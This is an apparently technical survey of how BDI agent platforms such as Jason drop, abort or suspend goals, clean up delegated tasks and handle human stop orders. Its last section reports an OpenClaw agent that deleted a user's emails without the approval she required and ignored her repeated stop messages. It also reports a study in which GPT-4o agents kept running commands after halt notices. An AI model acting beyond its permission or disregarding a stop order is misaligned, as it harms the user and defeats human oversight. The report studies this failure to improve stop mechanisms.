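| SPARK | Failure method | Abort method | None |
| GORITE | Ordinary code in the plan | Ordinary code in the plan | Goal states, no cleanup methods |
| GOAL | No method | No method | None |

The published table lists no failure or abort method for Jadex, but the text describes three Java methods, for plans that have passed, failed or been aborted, each of which a programmer can override to clean up. The text is probably right, because it is more specific. The withdrawal of Alice's clearance request would then go in the *aborted* method of the clearance plan. Jadex also ends a goal's plans and subgoals when it suspends the goal, so the programmer should test whether the *aborted* methods run then too. If they don't, the manager keeps the request during the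 pause.

The table also lists GOAL as supporting aborting, but the text describes it as only dropping goals. "Abort" in the table seems to mean that a programmer can end a goal early, with or without cleanup. In GOAL, some other part of the program would have to carry out the withdrawal. GOAL also has no command for suspending a goal.

JACK has failure methods, which can handle the manager's refusal, but no abort methods to handle Alice's change of mind. SPARK has both. Its programmers can also write meta-level procedures that replace the platform's usual response to a failure, including the failure of a failure method. Neither platform can suspend a goal.

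In GORITE, a Java framework, code in a plan directly sets the goal's state to passed, failed, stopped, blocked or cancelled, where "blocked" corresponds to suspended and "cancelled" to aborted. Nothing runs automatically when the state changes, so the programmer has to put the cleanup before the line that changes it.

The comparison dates from 2015. The standard introductions to SPARK (from 2004), Jadex and JACK (both from 2005) and GOAL (from 2009) are older, so anyone choosing a platform should check the current manuals. Jason has changed considerably since the comparison. Hübner, one of its two main developers, dates the first release to January 2004. Jason (2024) dates version 3.3 to February 2024, and ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, recorded a change to the code in December 2025.

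### Alice's cancellation in Jason

A programmer could write the main plans for Alice's paper like this:

```
+!submit_paper(P)
   <- !allocate_number(P);
      !track_abstract(P);
      !get_clearance(P) |&| !track_writing(P);
      !hand_in(P).

+!get_clearance(P)
   <- !send_request(P);
      .wait(answered(P));
      -requested(P);
      ?approved(P).

+!send_request(P)
   <- email_manager(P);
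      +requested(P).
```

In a plan body, `!` adopts a subgoal, while `?`, `+` and `-` test, add and delete beliefs, as in CAN. The operator `|&|` runs two branches in parallel and waits for both. Commands whose names start with a dot are built into Jason. The belief "requested" means that the manager has an unanswered request.

The cleanup takes a few more plans:

```
+cancelled(P)
   <- .fail_goal(submit_paper(P)).

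-!submit_paper(P)
   <- !withdraw_request(P);
      !cancel_number(P).

+!withdraw_request(P) : requested(P)
   <- email_withdrawal(P);
      -requested(P);
      +withdrawn(P).
+!withdraw_request(P).

+!cancel_number(P) : number(P,N)
   <- notify_registry(N);
      -number(P,N).
+!cancel_number(P).
```

When Alice cancels, the assistant adds the belief "cancelled", which triggers the first of these plans. The command `.fail_goal` ends the submission goal as if its plan had failed. Jason then generates the event `-!submit_paper`, and the assistant withdraws the request and cancels the number. If there is nothing to withdraw or cancel, the assistant uses the plan with an empty body, which succeeds at once.

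The assistant doesn't look for another way to submit the paper. Other platforms typically try the next applicable plan after a failure, but according to Jason's FAQ, a Jason agent tries again only if the goal-deletion plan includes a new attempt. The agent then checks again which plans apply. Some platforms instead reuse the list they made when they chose the first plan, which may be out of date.

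The withdrawal is in the submission plan's cleanup because Jason drops lower goals without running their failure plans. According to Jason's guide to concurrency, when an agent fails a goal whose plan has parallel branches, Jason drops the branches and the goals in between, then handles the failure of the goal at the top. If the programmer had put the withdrawal in a plan for `-!get_clearance`, which seems the natural place, the assistant would never have sent it.

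| Part of the ordered cleanup | Who provides it |
|---|---|
| Stopping everything below the submission goal | Jason |
| Not trying another plan for the goal | Jason |
| Starting the submission goal's cleanup | Jason, if there is a goal-deletion plan |
| Cleaning up after the lower plans, in the right order | The programmer |
| Recording what the assistant has done | The programmer |
| Distinguishing an abort from a failure | The programmer |
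| Passing the failure on to a higher goal | The programmer |

The assistant also runs `-!submit_paper` if the manager refuses clearance. This happens to suit the example. The number is useless in both cases, and the assistant has already deleted "requested" by then, so it doesn't withdraw a request that the manager has answered. If the two cases needed different cleanup, the programmer could write two goal-deletion plans and make "cancelled" the precondition of one.

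### When the cleanup ends

In their lecture slides *Multiagent Systems*, Nebel, Becker-Asano and Wölfl (2014) explain that once a goal-deletion plan has finished, the agent continues as if it had achieved the goal. This rule can cause serious mistakes. For example, a programmer might add a plan for `-!get_clearance` that only records the manager's refusal. If the manager refuses, the assistant records it and the clearance branch ends normally. When Alice has finished writing, the assistant submits a paper that she has no permission to publish.

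To prevent this, the cleanup plan should end with the command `.fail`. The failure then passes to the nearest higher goal that has a goal-deletion plan. This works only in version 2.5 (June 2020) and later. In earlier versions, a failure inside a goal-deletion plan removed the whole intention, so the assistant would not have run the submission plan's cleanup.

A programmer can make cleanup run from the bottom up by ending each cleanup plan with `.fail` and having the assistant fail the lowest goal in progress instead of the submission goal. The assistant cleans up that goal, and the failure then triggers the cleanup of each higher goal in turn. But the programmer has to find out which goal is the lowest, and if several branches are running, each may need its own cleanup before the failure reaches the goal they share.

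The same rule is useful when the cleanup itself goes wrong. If the mail server is down, the withdrawal fails, the plan for `-!submit_paper` fails with it, and the assistant never cancels the number. One more plan solves this:

```
-!withdraw_request(P)
   <- .send(alice, tell, still_pending(P)).
```

The assistant tells Alice that the manager still has the request, then cancels the number as it would have if the withdrawal had succeeded. Neither the procedure by Thangarajah and colleagues nor Robust Agent Compensation combines reporting a failure with finishing the rest of the cleanup. A programmer can also set a deadline, which Jason has supported since 2013, so that the withdrawal counts as failed if the mail server hasn't responded after, say, a minute.

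### Other ways to stop a goal in Jason

The command `.drop_intention` removes the intention, even if it is suspended. Jason's *Class drop_intention* specifies that the command produces no event, so no goal-deletion plan can run, and the number and the request remain. It is the wrong command for Alice's cancellation, although its name may sound closer to what she wants than `.fail_goal` does.

The command `.succeed_goal` ends a goal as if the agent had achieved it. It fits the case in which the company starts granting clearance automatically. The assistant gives up waiting and goes on with the submission plan, but Jason discards the work below the goal without cleanup, so the programmer has to add the withdrawal:

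```
+automatic_clearance(P)
   <- .succeed_goal(get_clearance(P));
      !withdraw_request(P).
```

The sources differ on which cleanup `.fail_goal` triggers. According to Jason's reference page, *Class fail_goal*, failing the clearance goal generates the event `-!get_clearance`. In the formal rules by Bordini and Hübner, and in a University of Liverpool lecture, the event is generated for the goal whose plan created the clearance goal, so it would be `-!submit_paper`. As printed, the formal rules also have no effect on a top-level goal, because no plan created it, so Alice's cancellation would do nothing. The reference page describes the current software and is the better guide, but a programmer should test the command before relying on it.

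An agent may also need to clean up because somebody is shutting it down. Since 2019, Jason's commands for stopping a whole system or killing a single agent have accepted a delay. With a two-second delay before a shutdown, each agent receives a signal that it has two seconds left, which a plan can respond to. That may be enough time to email a withdrawal but not to confirm that the manager received it. Without the delay, agents get no such warning before a shutdown.

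### Putting the paper on hold in Jason

Jason's `.suspend` command stops every intention for a goal until `.resume` restarts it. Neither command cleans up or prepares anything, so the programmer has to add both:

```
+on_hold(P)
   <- .suspend(submit_paper(P));
      !withdraw_request(P).

-on_hold(P) : withdrawn(P)
   <- -withdrawn(P);
      !send_request(P);
      .resume(submit_paper(P)).
-on_hold(P)
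   <- .resume(submit_paper(P)).
```

The assistant stops the work before withdrawing the request, and sends a new request before resuming the work. `.fail_goal` also finds suspended intentions, so Alice can give up the paper while it is on hold. In that case the assistant no longer believes "requested", so it cancels the number without sending a second withdrawal.

The programmer could also attach the cleanup to the goal itself. Since 2010, Jason has generated *meta-events* when a goal starts, finishes, fails, is suspended or is resumed. According to Jason's *Class suspend*, `.suspend` produces one of these events, and a plan that responds to it works much like a suspend method. `.resume` produces another, which can trigger the equivalent of a resume method.

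But Jason also counts a goal as suspended while the agent is waiting for a condition or for an action to finish. A plan that withdrew the request whenever Jason suspended the clearance goal would therefore withdraw it as soon as the assistant had emailed the manager and begun to wait for the answer. The meta-event includes the reason for the suspension, so the plan must check that the reason was a `.suspend` command. Elsewhere in the program, Jason's `.suspended` command provides the reason.

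The assistant also needs to finish putting a submission on hold before it starts resuming it. Suppose Alice puts the paper on hold and changes her mind while the withdrawal is still going out. The assistant doesn't yet believe "withdrawn", so it uses the last plan above and resumes the submission without a new request. The withdrawal then reaches the manager, and the assistant waits for an answer to a request that no longer exists.

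### Atomic plans

Jason normally alternates between intentions, so the assistant could handle Alice's cancellation between the two steps of the plan for `!send_request`. If it has emailed the manager but not yet added "requested", the cleanup finds no record of a request to withdraw, and the manager still has the request.

Jason pauses an intention while its action is in progress and lets the agent's other intentions continue. If Alice cancels while the email is being sent, Jason can remove the paused intention, but the email still arrives. Actions in Jason run to completion, as Harland and colleagues assume, but the agent may start cleaning up before they finish.

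Labelling the plan *atomic* closes the gap:

```
@send[atomic]
+!send_request(P)
   <- email_manager(P);
      +requested(P).
```

While an atomic plan runs, Jason runs no other intention, and the plan's subgoals also become atomic. The assistant records the request before it responds to the cancellation, so the cleanup withdraws the request. Labelling the plan for `+on_hold` as atomic too would prevent the assistant from resuming before a withdrawal is complete.

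While an atomic plan runs, the agent stops doing everything else, including work unrelated to the goal. Jason's collection of programming patterns warns that an atomic plan can make an agent unresponsive if its steps take long. If the mail server takes 30 seconds, Alice's assistant ignores everybody for that time. If the programmer labelled the whole clearance plan atomic, it would include the wait for the manager, and Alice might be unable to cancel anything for two weeks. An atomic plan should therefore contain only the steps that belong together, and never a wait for a person.

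The programmer could instead record the request before sending it. The assistant would then remain responsive, but a cancellation at the wrong moment could make it withdraw a request that is still on its way.

Jason's patterns include a less drastic alternative, in which intentions for the same goal queue up and each suspends itself until the previous one finishes. This would stop two intentions from steering a robot to different places at once, while letting the robot's other work continue. It wouldn't protect the clearance request, because the cancellation is not another attempt at the same goal, so it doesn't join the queue.

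A programmer can also replace the function that chooses which intention runs next, for example to put cancellations first. *Pitfalls of Jason Concurrency* warns that the program's correctness then depends on the configuration it runs under, so readers can't judge it from the code alone.

### Plans that contain their own reactions

In the Jason example, nothing but the programmer's choice of names connects the plan for submitting a paper with the plan that responds to a cancellation. A programmer who copies the first plan into another agent can easily forget the second. Ricci, Bordini and colleagues (2018), in *AgentSpeak(ER)*, proposed a language in which a plan can contain its own reactions to events. ("ER" stands for encapsulated reactivity.)

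A plan in AgentSpeak(ER) can have the following parts besides its trigger and precondition:

- a main body, as before;
- reactions, which are available only while the plan is running;
- plans for subgoals that matter only within this plan;
- goal-deletion plans for failures that occur while the plan is running;
- a *goal condition*, which ends the plan as soon as it becomes true.

When an event triggers a reaction, the agent pauses the main body, carries out the reaction, and then resumes the body. A failure in a reaction also generates a goal-deletion event. In ordinary Jason, a programmer can catch such a failure only by making the whole reaction a separate subgoal.

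In a longer chapter on AgentSpeak(ER), Ricci and colleagues give the example of an agent that counts down from a number and should stop when it perceives the signal "stop". If each number requires a long computation, an AgentSpeak programmer needs a second plan that drops the counting intention when the signal arrives. In AgentSpeak(ER), the programmer makes "stop" part of the goal condition, and the counting plan ends by itself.

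Alice's cancellation could look like this, if the assistant pursues its subgoals one at a time:

```
+!submit_paper(P) <: submitted(P) | closed(P) {
   <- !allocate_number(P);
      !track_abstract(P);
      !get_clearance(P);
      !track_writing(P);
      !hand_in(P);
      +submitted(P).

   +cancelled(P)
      <- !withdraw_request(P);
         !cancel_number(P);
         +closed(P).
}
```

The goal condition follows the symbol `<:`. When Alice cancels, the assistant pauses the submission, withdraws the request, cancels the number and adds the belief "closed". This belief makes the goal condition true, which ends the submission plan and everything below it. The language has a built-in way to pause the plan during cleanup, whereas Harland and colleagues add a guard to every step.

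If "cancelled" itself were in the goal condition, the submission plan would disappear before its reaction to the cancellation could start. This is because, in the algorithm that Bordini and colleagues published, the agent removes every plan whose goal condition is true before it responds to new events. Ricci and colleagues avoid this in a second version of the counting example, where the agent reacts to "stop" by printing a message and adding the belief "done", and only "done" is in the goal condition.

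The language doesn't order the cleanup of several plans either. When an event occurs, the agent searches the whole intention for applicable reactions but carries out only one. If the submission plan and the clearance plan both reacted to the cancellation, the assistant might withdraw the request but leave the number in the registry, or the reverse. The programmer still has to collect the cleanup in one place or pass it upwards through failures.

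In the version of in-plan reactions for ASTRA, another AgentSpeak platform, the agent looks for plans inside the running intention before it looks elsewhere. A programmer who extends an existing agent therefore can't override a plan that the original author put inside another. This protects a carefully written withdrawal but also makes a faulty one harder to replace.

### How researchers evaluated the extension

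The first prototypes ran on Jason and ASTRA. The chapter by Ricci and colleagues includes a case study of the Minority Game, in which players choose between two options and those on the less popular side win. Bordini and colleagues then measured performance and published a three-page summary of this work in 2020. Jason's *Releases* lists the extension as the main new feature of version 3.0, which came out in September 2021, so programmers can use it in the current platform.

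Their test used the Contract Net Protocol, in which one agent announces a task, others send bids or refusals, and the first agent picks a winner. One agent ran many such negotiations at once with eleven potential bidders. In the extended version of Jason, the goal of collecting bids contains the reactions to the replies. The plan specifies that this goal ends when everyone has replied or after four seconds, whichever comes first.

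The total time grew in proportion to the number of negotiations, and the extended version was faster than ordinary Jason. Bordini and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. The ordinary agent spent time considering what to do with early bids while it was still sending announcements. It also had to check repeatedly that it was not already awarding the same contract, and that check takes longer the more intentions an agent has. The extended version of ASTRA, running almost identical programs, was also faster than the original.

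Bordini and colleagues caution that the gain in Jason may be specific to this application, and they consider the programs' clearer structure more important. They did not measure whether programmers make fewer mistakes with the extension. No agent in the test had to cancel a task after others had bid for it, so the results provide little evidence of how well the extension supports cleanup.

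## Delegated tasks and commitments to other agents

If an agent delegates a task to a second agent and then stops the goal that the task was for, the second agent keeps working. The first agent's cleanup method can send the second agent a message, but it cannot inspect or delete the second agent's goals and plans. A third agent may also be relying on the result of the task.

Suppose the finance office agreed to approve Alice's travel budget if her assistant wrote a report on the cost of last year's conferences. The office has approved the budget. The assistant lacks the figures, so it has offered a second agent, the collector, 300 dollars to get them. The collector has asked 40 employees for their receipts and received 25 replies. Alice now puts the report on hold and cancels it a week later.

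### What a commitment is

Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, in *Relating Goal and Commitment Semantics*, describe such relationships as commitments. In this sense, a commitment is a promise from one agent to another. The *debtor* promises the *creditor* to bring about a result if a condition becomes true. (The formal terms for the condition and the result are antecedent and consequent.) The example contains two commitments:

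| | Report | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Debtor | Assistant | Assistant |
| Creditor | Finance office | Collector |
| Condition | The office approves the budget | The collector delivers all the figures |
| Promised result | The report | 300 dollars |
| State | Detached | Conditional |

The assistant is the debtor even for the task it delegated. The collector has promised nothing and is working because it wants the payment.

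Once the debtor has created a commitment, it is in one of these states:

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Conditional | The condition is not yet true |
| Detached | The condition is true, so the debtor owes the result |
| Pending | The debtor has suspended the commitment |
| Satisfied | The promised result is true |
| Expired | The condition can no longer become true |
| Terminated | The debtor cancelled while the commitment was Conditional, or the creditor released the debtor |
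| Violated | The debtor cancelled while the commitment was Detached, or can no longer deliver what it owes |

The debtor can suspend, reactivate or cancel a commitment, while the creditor can only release the debtor from it. Cancelling violates the commitment only if the creditor has already met its condition. The assistant can therefore cancel its offer to the collector without violating anything, even though the collector has done more than half the work. But cancelling the report would violate its commitment to the office, which has already done its part. Any penalty has to come from outside the commitment, as when an online marketplace closes the account of a buyer who doesn't pay.

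The rules for Pending commitments favour the debtor. A Pending commitment can change only when the debtor reactivates it. Until then, the creditor cannot release the debtor, and the commitment cannot become Violated even if a deadline passes. The assistant could therefore suspend its promise the day before the report was due and miss the deadline without violating the commitment. Requiring the creditor's consent to suspend a Detached commitment would be fairer.

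### Rules that connect goals and commitments

An agent's goals are private, so the collector cannot see that the assistant has suspended one, but it can see the commitment because both agents keep a record of it. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith therefore wrote rules that carry a change from one agent's goal to the commitment, and from the commitment to the other agent's goal. They presented a first set at a workshop in 2011 and a revised set in *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments* (2019).

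The rules involve three goals. The debtor has an *end goal*, which is its reason for making the offer, here to have the figures. The creditor has a *means goal*, which is to meet the condition by collecting them. The debtor also has a *discharge goal*, which is to deliver the promised result by paying. The main rules for stopping and resuming are as follows:

| Event | What the debtor may do | What the creditor may do |
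|---|---|---|
| The debtor suspends its end goal | Suspend the commitment and the discharge goal | Suspend the means goal |
| The debtor resumes its end goal | Reactivate the commitment | Resume the means goal |
| The end goal fails, or the debtor aborts it | Cancel the commitment, after reactivating it if it is Pending | End the means goal |
| The creditor has no way to meet the condition | End the discharge goal | Release the debtor |
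| The debtor owes the result but has no goal of delivering it | Cancel, and so violate, the commitment | |

An agent keeps a commitment or goal that still serves another purpose. If Alice also needed the figures for a tax return, the assistant would leave its offer to the collector in place.

All these rules are optional. If several apply, the agent chooses among them, and it can take at most one action on each commitment per cycle.

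Telang and colleagues give the example of an airline that has promised to pay a manufacturer for an engine and its maintenance. The airline suspends its goal of getting the engine, then its promise to pay. In response, the manufacturer suspends its goal of supplying the engine. When the airline resumes its goal, it also resumes its promise, and the manufacturer then resumes its own goal.

Under the 2019 rules, the manufacturer would have carried on because the same goal also serves its separate promise to supply the engine if the airline paid. The airline is the creditor of that promise, so the airline cannot suspend it. Two agents that have made promises to each other need to suspend both promises.

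Programmers can try this approach in JaCaMo+, a platform on which Jason agents reason about commitments. It implements the earlier set of rules.

### Proofs and assumptions

An agent's goals and commitments are *coherent* if their states match. For example, if the end goal is suspended, the commitment should be Pending, and if the commitment is Pending, the means goal should be suspended. In 2011, Telang and colleagues only conjectured that their rules lead to coherence. *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments* proves that agents in an incoherent state later reach a coherent one, as long as no end goal keeps changing state forever, for instance between active and suspended. The proof relies on several assumptions:

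- Every agent follows the rules and eventually applies a rule that is applicable.
- No agent neglects a goal or commitment forever.
- Both agents always see a commitment in the same state, because messages arrive at once.
- A condition that has become true stays true, like "the figures arrived by Friday".
- All goals are achieve goals, and no debtor transfers its promise to another agent.

The theorem sets no time limit, and the agents can become incoherent again afterwards. Coherence also does not mean success, since the two states match even if the assistant abandons the report and violates its promise.

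The assumption about messages is the least realistic. Suppose the collector sends the figures just as the assistant sends a cancellation. The assistant believes it cancelled in time, while the collector believes it has earned 300 dollars. Chopra and Singh have shown how additional messages can bring such conflicting records back into agreement.

The printed rules also contain a mistake that affects aborting. The rule for cancelling an offer applies to commitments that support a failed or terminated goal, but the definition of "support" covers only inactive, active or suspended goals. The rule can therefore never apply, although the proof uses it. An implementer can fix this by recording, before a goal ends, which commitments support it.

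*Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems* extends the idea of coherence to promises to keep a condition true, such as a list of expenses being up to date. The condition can become false and then true again.

### Alice stops the report

When Alice puts the report on hold, the assistant suspends the report goal and its subgoal of having the figures. It then suspends its offer to the collector, and the collector stops collecting.

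The promise to the finance office is harder to pause. It is Detached, and one of the rules has an agent resume a suspended discharge goal when the commitment is Detached, so the assistant would have a reason to restart the report immediately. It can prevent this by suspending the promise too, but another rule has a debtor reactivate a Pending commitment once it has got what it wanted, and the assistant already has the budget. Reactivating the promise seems right, since the office has done its part. The assistant should instead ask the office to release it from the promise and accept a new one with a later deadline.

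A week later, Alice abandons the report. The offer to the collector is Pending, so the assistant has to reactivate it in one cycle and cancel it in the next. In between, the collector sees an active offer and may start work again. If it needed only one more receipt, it could deliver the figures before the cancellation, and cancelling would then be a violation. Letting the debtor cancel a Pending commitment directly would remove this risk.

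After the cancellation, the collector ends its goal. It receives nothing for the 25 replies because the condition was to deliver all the figures. A designer who considers this unfair can add another commitment, for example that the assistant pays 100 dollars if it cancels after collection has begun. The engine manufacturer has a similar commitment to pay the airline a penalty when an engine is out of service.

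If the assistant still owes the report, aborting the report goal makes two rules applicable. The assistant can either adopt a new goal of delivering the report or cancel its promise. Following the first rule would restart the work Alice had just stopped. A designer should ensure that Alice's decision rules out this option, and have the assistant ask the office to release it from the promise before cancelling.

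### Compensating for the collector's work

The collector has stopped, but 15 employees are still looking for receipts. The commitment rules don't cover this, because they treat dropping and aborting a goal as the same change of state, so whether anybody tells the employees depends on the collector's own cleanup.

In 2004, Unruh, Bailey and Ramamohanarao extended semantic compensation to delegated tasks. In a multi-agent system, the agents' failure-handling components also handle the interactions between agents that a failure or cancellation requires.

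Stating the compensation as a goal suits the example well, because the two agents know different things. The assistant knows that Alice no longer wants the report, so it can decide to cancel the task and whether its effects need compensation. It might set the goal that no employee is still being asked for receipts. The collector decides how to achieve this, since it knows whom it asked and who has replied. A conversation along these lines could consist of the following messages:

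| From | Message |
|---|---|
| Assistant | Cancel the task |
| Collector | Stopped, with 15 requests still open |
| Assistant | Please make sure that no requests remain open |
| Collector | Agreed, refused, or agreed on a condition |
| Collector | Done, failed, or result unknown |

Unruh and colleagues keep this conversation separate from the application's logic so that developers can design the two independently. The ordinary conversation about the figures might have three steps, in which the assistant makes an offer and the collector accepts it and then delivers the figures. A cancellation can arrive before or after any of these steps. If the programmer handled cancellations within the ordinary conversation, each step would need extra branches, and the programmer would have to write similar branches for booking hotels and ordering laptops. A separate protocol can serve all these tasks,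 and agents then respond to failures more consistently.

The separation works only if both agents support the protocol, and an airline's booking system, for instance, may not. The components also have to match each message to its task. The scheme is designed for failed and cancelled tasks, so a developer would have to add messages for putting a task on hold.

Newer systems can fail to handle delegation. Robust Agent Compensation, by Perera and colleagues, treats a tool call with no known compensation as harmless, so an agent that received its task through such a call keeps working on it after the delegating agent aborts.

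### If the other agent refuses or cannot compensate

The collector is autonomous and may refuse to contact the employees again, and neither approach lets the assistant force it to. Lessner's *An Agent Based Approach for the Decentralised Compensation of Business Processes* treats compensation between business partners as a commitment that holds under conditions the agents negotiate. These conditions can change and depend on each other. In one design, a mediating agent carries the compensation rules and asks the agents in reverse order whether they agree to compensate.

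Closing the requests is a goal the assistant cannot achieve alone, so it can use the tools it already has to negotiate, offering the collector, say, 50 dollars to do it. The collector has a strong bargaining position by then, because the requests are already out. It would be better to have the collector promise, when the task is delegated, to close all open requests if the assistant cancels. A refusal would then be a violation, for which the company could impose a penalty, but the requests would still be open.

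The collector may also be unable to compensate, perhaps because it is offline or has deleted its list of recipients. For the assistant, this is a failed compensation goal, so it can try another plan, such as writing to all 40 employees itself. No plan can recover the time that 25 of them have already spent. If every plan fails, the assistant should tell Alice, who may know somebody who can reach the employees.

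## Stop requests from people

When Alice tells her assistant to abort her submission, it keeps sending messages on her behalf until it has finished cleaning up. She probably won't mind if that takes half a minute, but someone standing next to a robot has more reason to care how long it keeps moving after being told to stop.

### How long an orderly abort takes

An agent can run a plan's abort method only after the plan's current action has ended and every active plan below it has finished its own cleanup. If the lower plans can clean up at the same time, aborting plan P takes this long:

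```
T(P) = max( r(P), T(C1), ..., T(Cn) ) + a(P)
```

Here r(P) is the time left in P's current action (zero if it has none), C1 to Cn are the active plans for P's subgoals, and a(P) is the length of P's abort method. Goals add almost no time, because the agent only has to drop them.

An abort takes as long as the longest path up the tree. A path's length is the time left in an action in progress plus the durations of all the abort methods between that action and the top. Speeding up a cleanup that isn't on the longest path doesn't shorten the abort.

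As an example with invented numbers, suppose a warehouse robot is filling an order. It is raising a box from a shelf while its software reserves a packing bench. All times are in seconds:

| Plan | Left in current action | Abort method | Length | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the box | 4 | Put the box back | 40 | 4 + 40 = 44 |
| Reserve a bench | 10 | Cancel the reservation | 3 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
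| Fill the order | 0 | Update the stock system | 5 | 44 + 5 = 49 |

If the agent drops the goal instead, it only has to wait 10 seconds for the two actions to end. But the robot is left holding a box in the air, the bench stays reserved, and the stock system still lists the order as open. Avoiding this takes 39 seconds. In both cases, the robot makes no progress on the order after the first 10 seconds.

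If the agent can do only one thing at a time, it has just one action in progress and must run the abort methods one after another. The total time is the time left in that action plus the length of every abort method in the active part of the tree. The total is 52 seconds if the robot is raising the box and 58 if it is reserving the bench. These are close to 49 because one method takes up most of the time. Ten branches that each need 20 seconds of cleanup would take 20 seconds in parallel and 200 in sequence. If all ten methods need the same gripper, they can't run in parallel even if the software allows it.

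The formula leaves out the time the agent takes to notice the order, and it gives a useful limit only if every abort method has a time limit. The published rules assume only that each method finishes in finite time, so a designer who wants to promise that the robot will stop moving within a minute has to set a time limit for each method and decide what happens if a method exceeds it.

### Stop categories for machines

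IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. The table is based on the descriptions in Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* and adds the nearest equivalent of each category in a BDI agent.

| Category | What the machine does | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts the power immediately | Drop |
| 1 | Stops under control, then cuts the power | Abort |
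| 2 | Stops under control and keeps the power on | Suspend |

A category 0 stop interrupts a movement halfway, whereas an agent that drops a goal lets the current action finish.

A category 1 stop is also much shorter than most aborts. According to the *Product manual* for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, the motors brake the robot and the controller cuts their power after about one second. The motors keep power only to bring the robot to rest, whereas an abort method may start new movements, such as putting the box back. A category 1 stop is therefore closer to the braking action that a designer can attach to a long drive.

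Suspending resembles category 2 more closely, since both keep what the machine needs to continue. But a suspend method can send messages or abort subgoals, and the agent may later resume the goal through its own deliberation. A person who pauses a robot to reach into it needs a reconsideration condition that only a person can make true, and preferably a switch as well.

The comparison fails most clearly for emergency stops. According to a summary of the standard in a manual from the motor maker JVL, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment, and must override all other functions in every mode. This rules out suspending. Aborting doesn't qualify either, because the published rules protect abort methods from later orders.

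The categories apply to a machine's movements, whereas an agent drops, aborts or suspends a particular goal. A robot that aborts one delivery can start the next a second later. Somebody who shouts "stop" probably wants to prevent the next delivery too, so the agent needs a separate command that stops all its goals and keeps it from adopting new ones.

Cutting the power isn't always the safest choice. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) points out that abruptly stopping a chemical plant can cause the release the stop was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to shut the plant down in a set order. The EU's AI Act requires that a high-risk system can "come to a halt in a safe state", but Perez objects that the Act doesn't specify what counts as a safe state or who may order the stop. For a robot holding a box overhead, the safe state depends on whether anyone is standing underneath.

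### When the person wants everything to halt

Because nothing may interrupt an abort method, the robot's response to a stop order can alarm the person who gives it. For example, an operator may tell the robot to stop, see it turn towards the shelf, and repeat the order with no effect.

How bad this is depends on why the person stopped the agent. If Alice no longer wants to attend the conference, the assistant is in a good position to clean up because it knows which messages it sent and to whom. But if she stopped it because it was emailing the wrong people, its abort methods may rely on the same mistaken beliefs and email those people again. She would then do better to drop the goal and clean up herself.

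A designer should therefore offer both an order to abort and an order to drop, and let the order to drop take effect during an abort. This wouldn't lead to an endless chain of abort methods, because dropping involves no cleanup. An interrupted abort could leave the cleanup half done, so the agent should keep a list of the remaining steps for the person to see. A robot would also need a gripper that keeps hold of the box when its program stops.

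The protected part of the cleanup can also be shorter. Suppose the abort method only lowers the box to the floor, which takes 5 seconds, and putting it back becomes a new goal. Aborting the fetch then takes 4 + 5 = 9 seconds, aborting the bench reservation still takes 13, and the whole abort takes 13 + 5 = 18 seconds instead of 49. The operator can abort the new goal like any other, or the agent can wait for permission before starting it. In the meantime the box stays on the floor, which may be unacceptable in a busy aisle.

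### Showing what the agent is still doing

People are less likely to repeat an order or shut the agent down if they can see that it is obeying. Archibald and colleagues extended CAN so that an agent can show a human teammate whether each request is pending, active, successful or failed. A request stays active until the agent removes the intention.

The agent also estimates its progress by counting elements along its path through the goal-plan tree. For a plan with two actions, the path is the event, the plan and the two actions, so an agent that has reached the first action is 75 percent done. If that action fails and the agent switches to a plan with three actions, the estimate falls to 40 percent.

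Neither measure was designed for aborting. While the agent ran its abort methods, the request would still be listed as active, just as it would if the order to stop had never arrived. A separate "stopping" status would be clearer, and the formula for T could supply the time left. Twenty seconds after the order, the warehouse robot's screen could look like this:

| Plan | Status | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
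| Fetch the box | Stopping: putting the box back | 24 |
| Reserve a bench | Stopped: reservation cancelled | 0 |
| Fill the order | Stopping: waiting for the box | 29 |

Archibald and colleagues also let a designer write rules for getting a person's attention. When their drone believes it has landed and parked because of engine trouble, it adopts the task of sending its position to its human teammate. The same kind of rule could alert an operator when an abort method fails or exceeds its time limit.

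### Asking a language model to stop

A BDI agent's program checks for an abort signal. An agent built on a language model may instead receive an order to stop as an ordinary message, which the model has to interpret and act on.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta, connected her email inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source agent. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. According to her account, which Willison (2026) reproduced with a description of her screenshot, the inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the conversation and lost her instruction in the process. The agent started deleting emails. Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but it kept executing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer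 that hosted it.

Sources differ on how many emails the agent deleted. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. The summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails, but an AI system wrote that summary. Yue described the agent as deleting her inbox quickly, so it probably did delete some.

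The cause was probably how OpenClaw handled her messages. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists phrases that abort a run without the model having to read them, including all three that Yue sent. OpenClaw (2026) added several of these phrases in a test version numbered for the day after Willison's post. The release notes don't mention Yue, but the overlap with her messages suggests that the agent had received them as ordinary text.

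A stop request sent as ordinary text can arrive too late. By default, OpenClaw delivers a message sent during a run after the current tool calls finish and before it next calls the model. In some modes, the message waits until the whole run is over. A stop phrase still works only when it is the whole message, so "Stop, you're deleting my mail" would go to the model as ordinary text. To end a background process, the user has to ask the agent to kill it, which again depends on the model following the request.

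A model may also carry on after reading a request to stop. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, gave agents the harmless task of checking a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest processes. After the first or second command, the agent received a notice to halt, run no more commands and report what it had done. The notice appeared at the end of a command's output in half the runs and as a message in the conversation in the other half.

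GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini didn't stop in any of 40 runs. When the notice was in the command output, they never mentioned it. When it was in the conversation, they acknowledged it in all 20 runs but ran about 2.5 more commands on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs with the notice in the command output.

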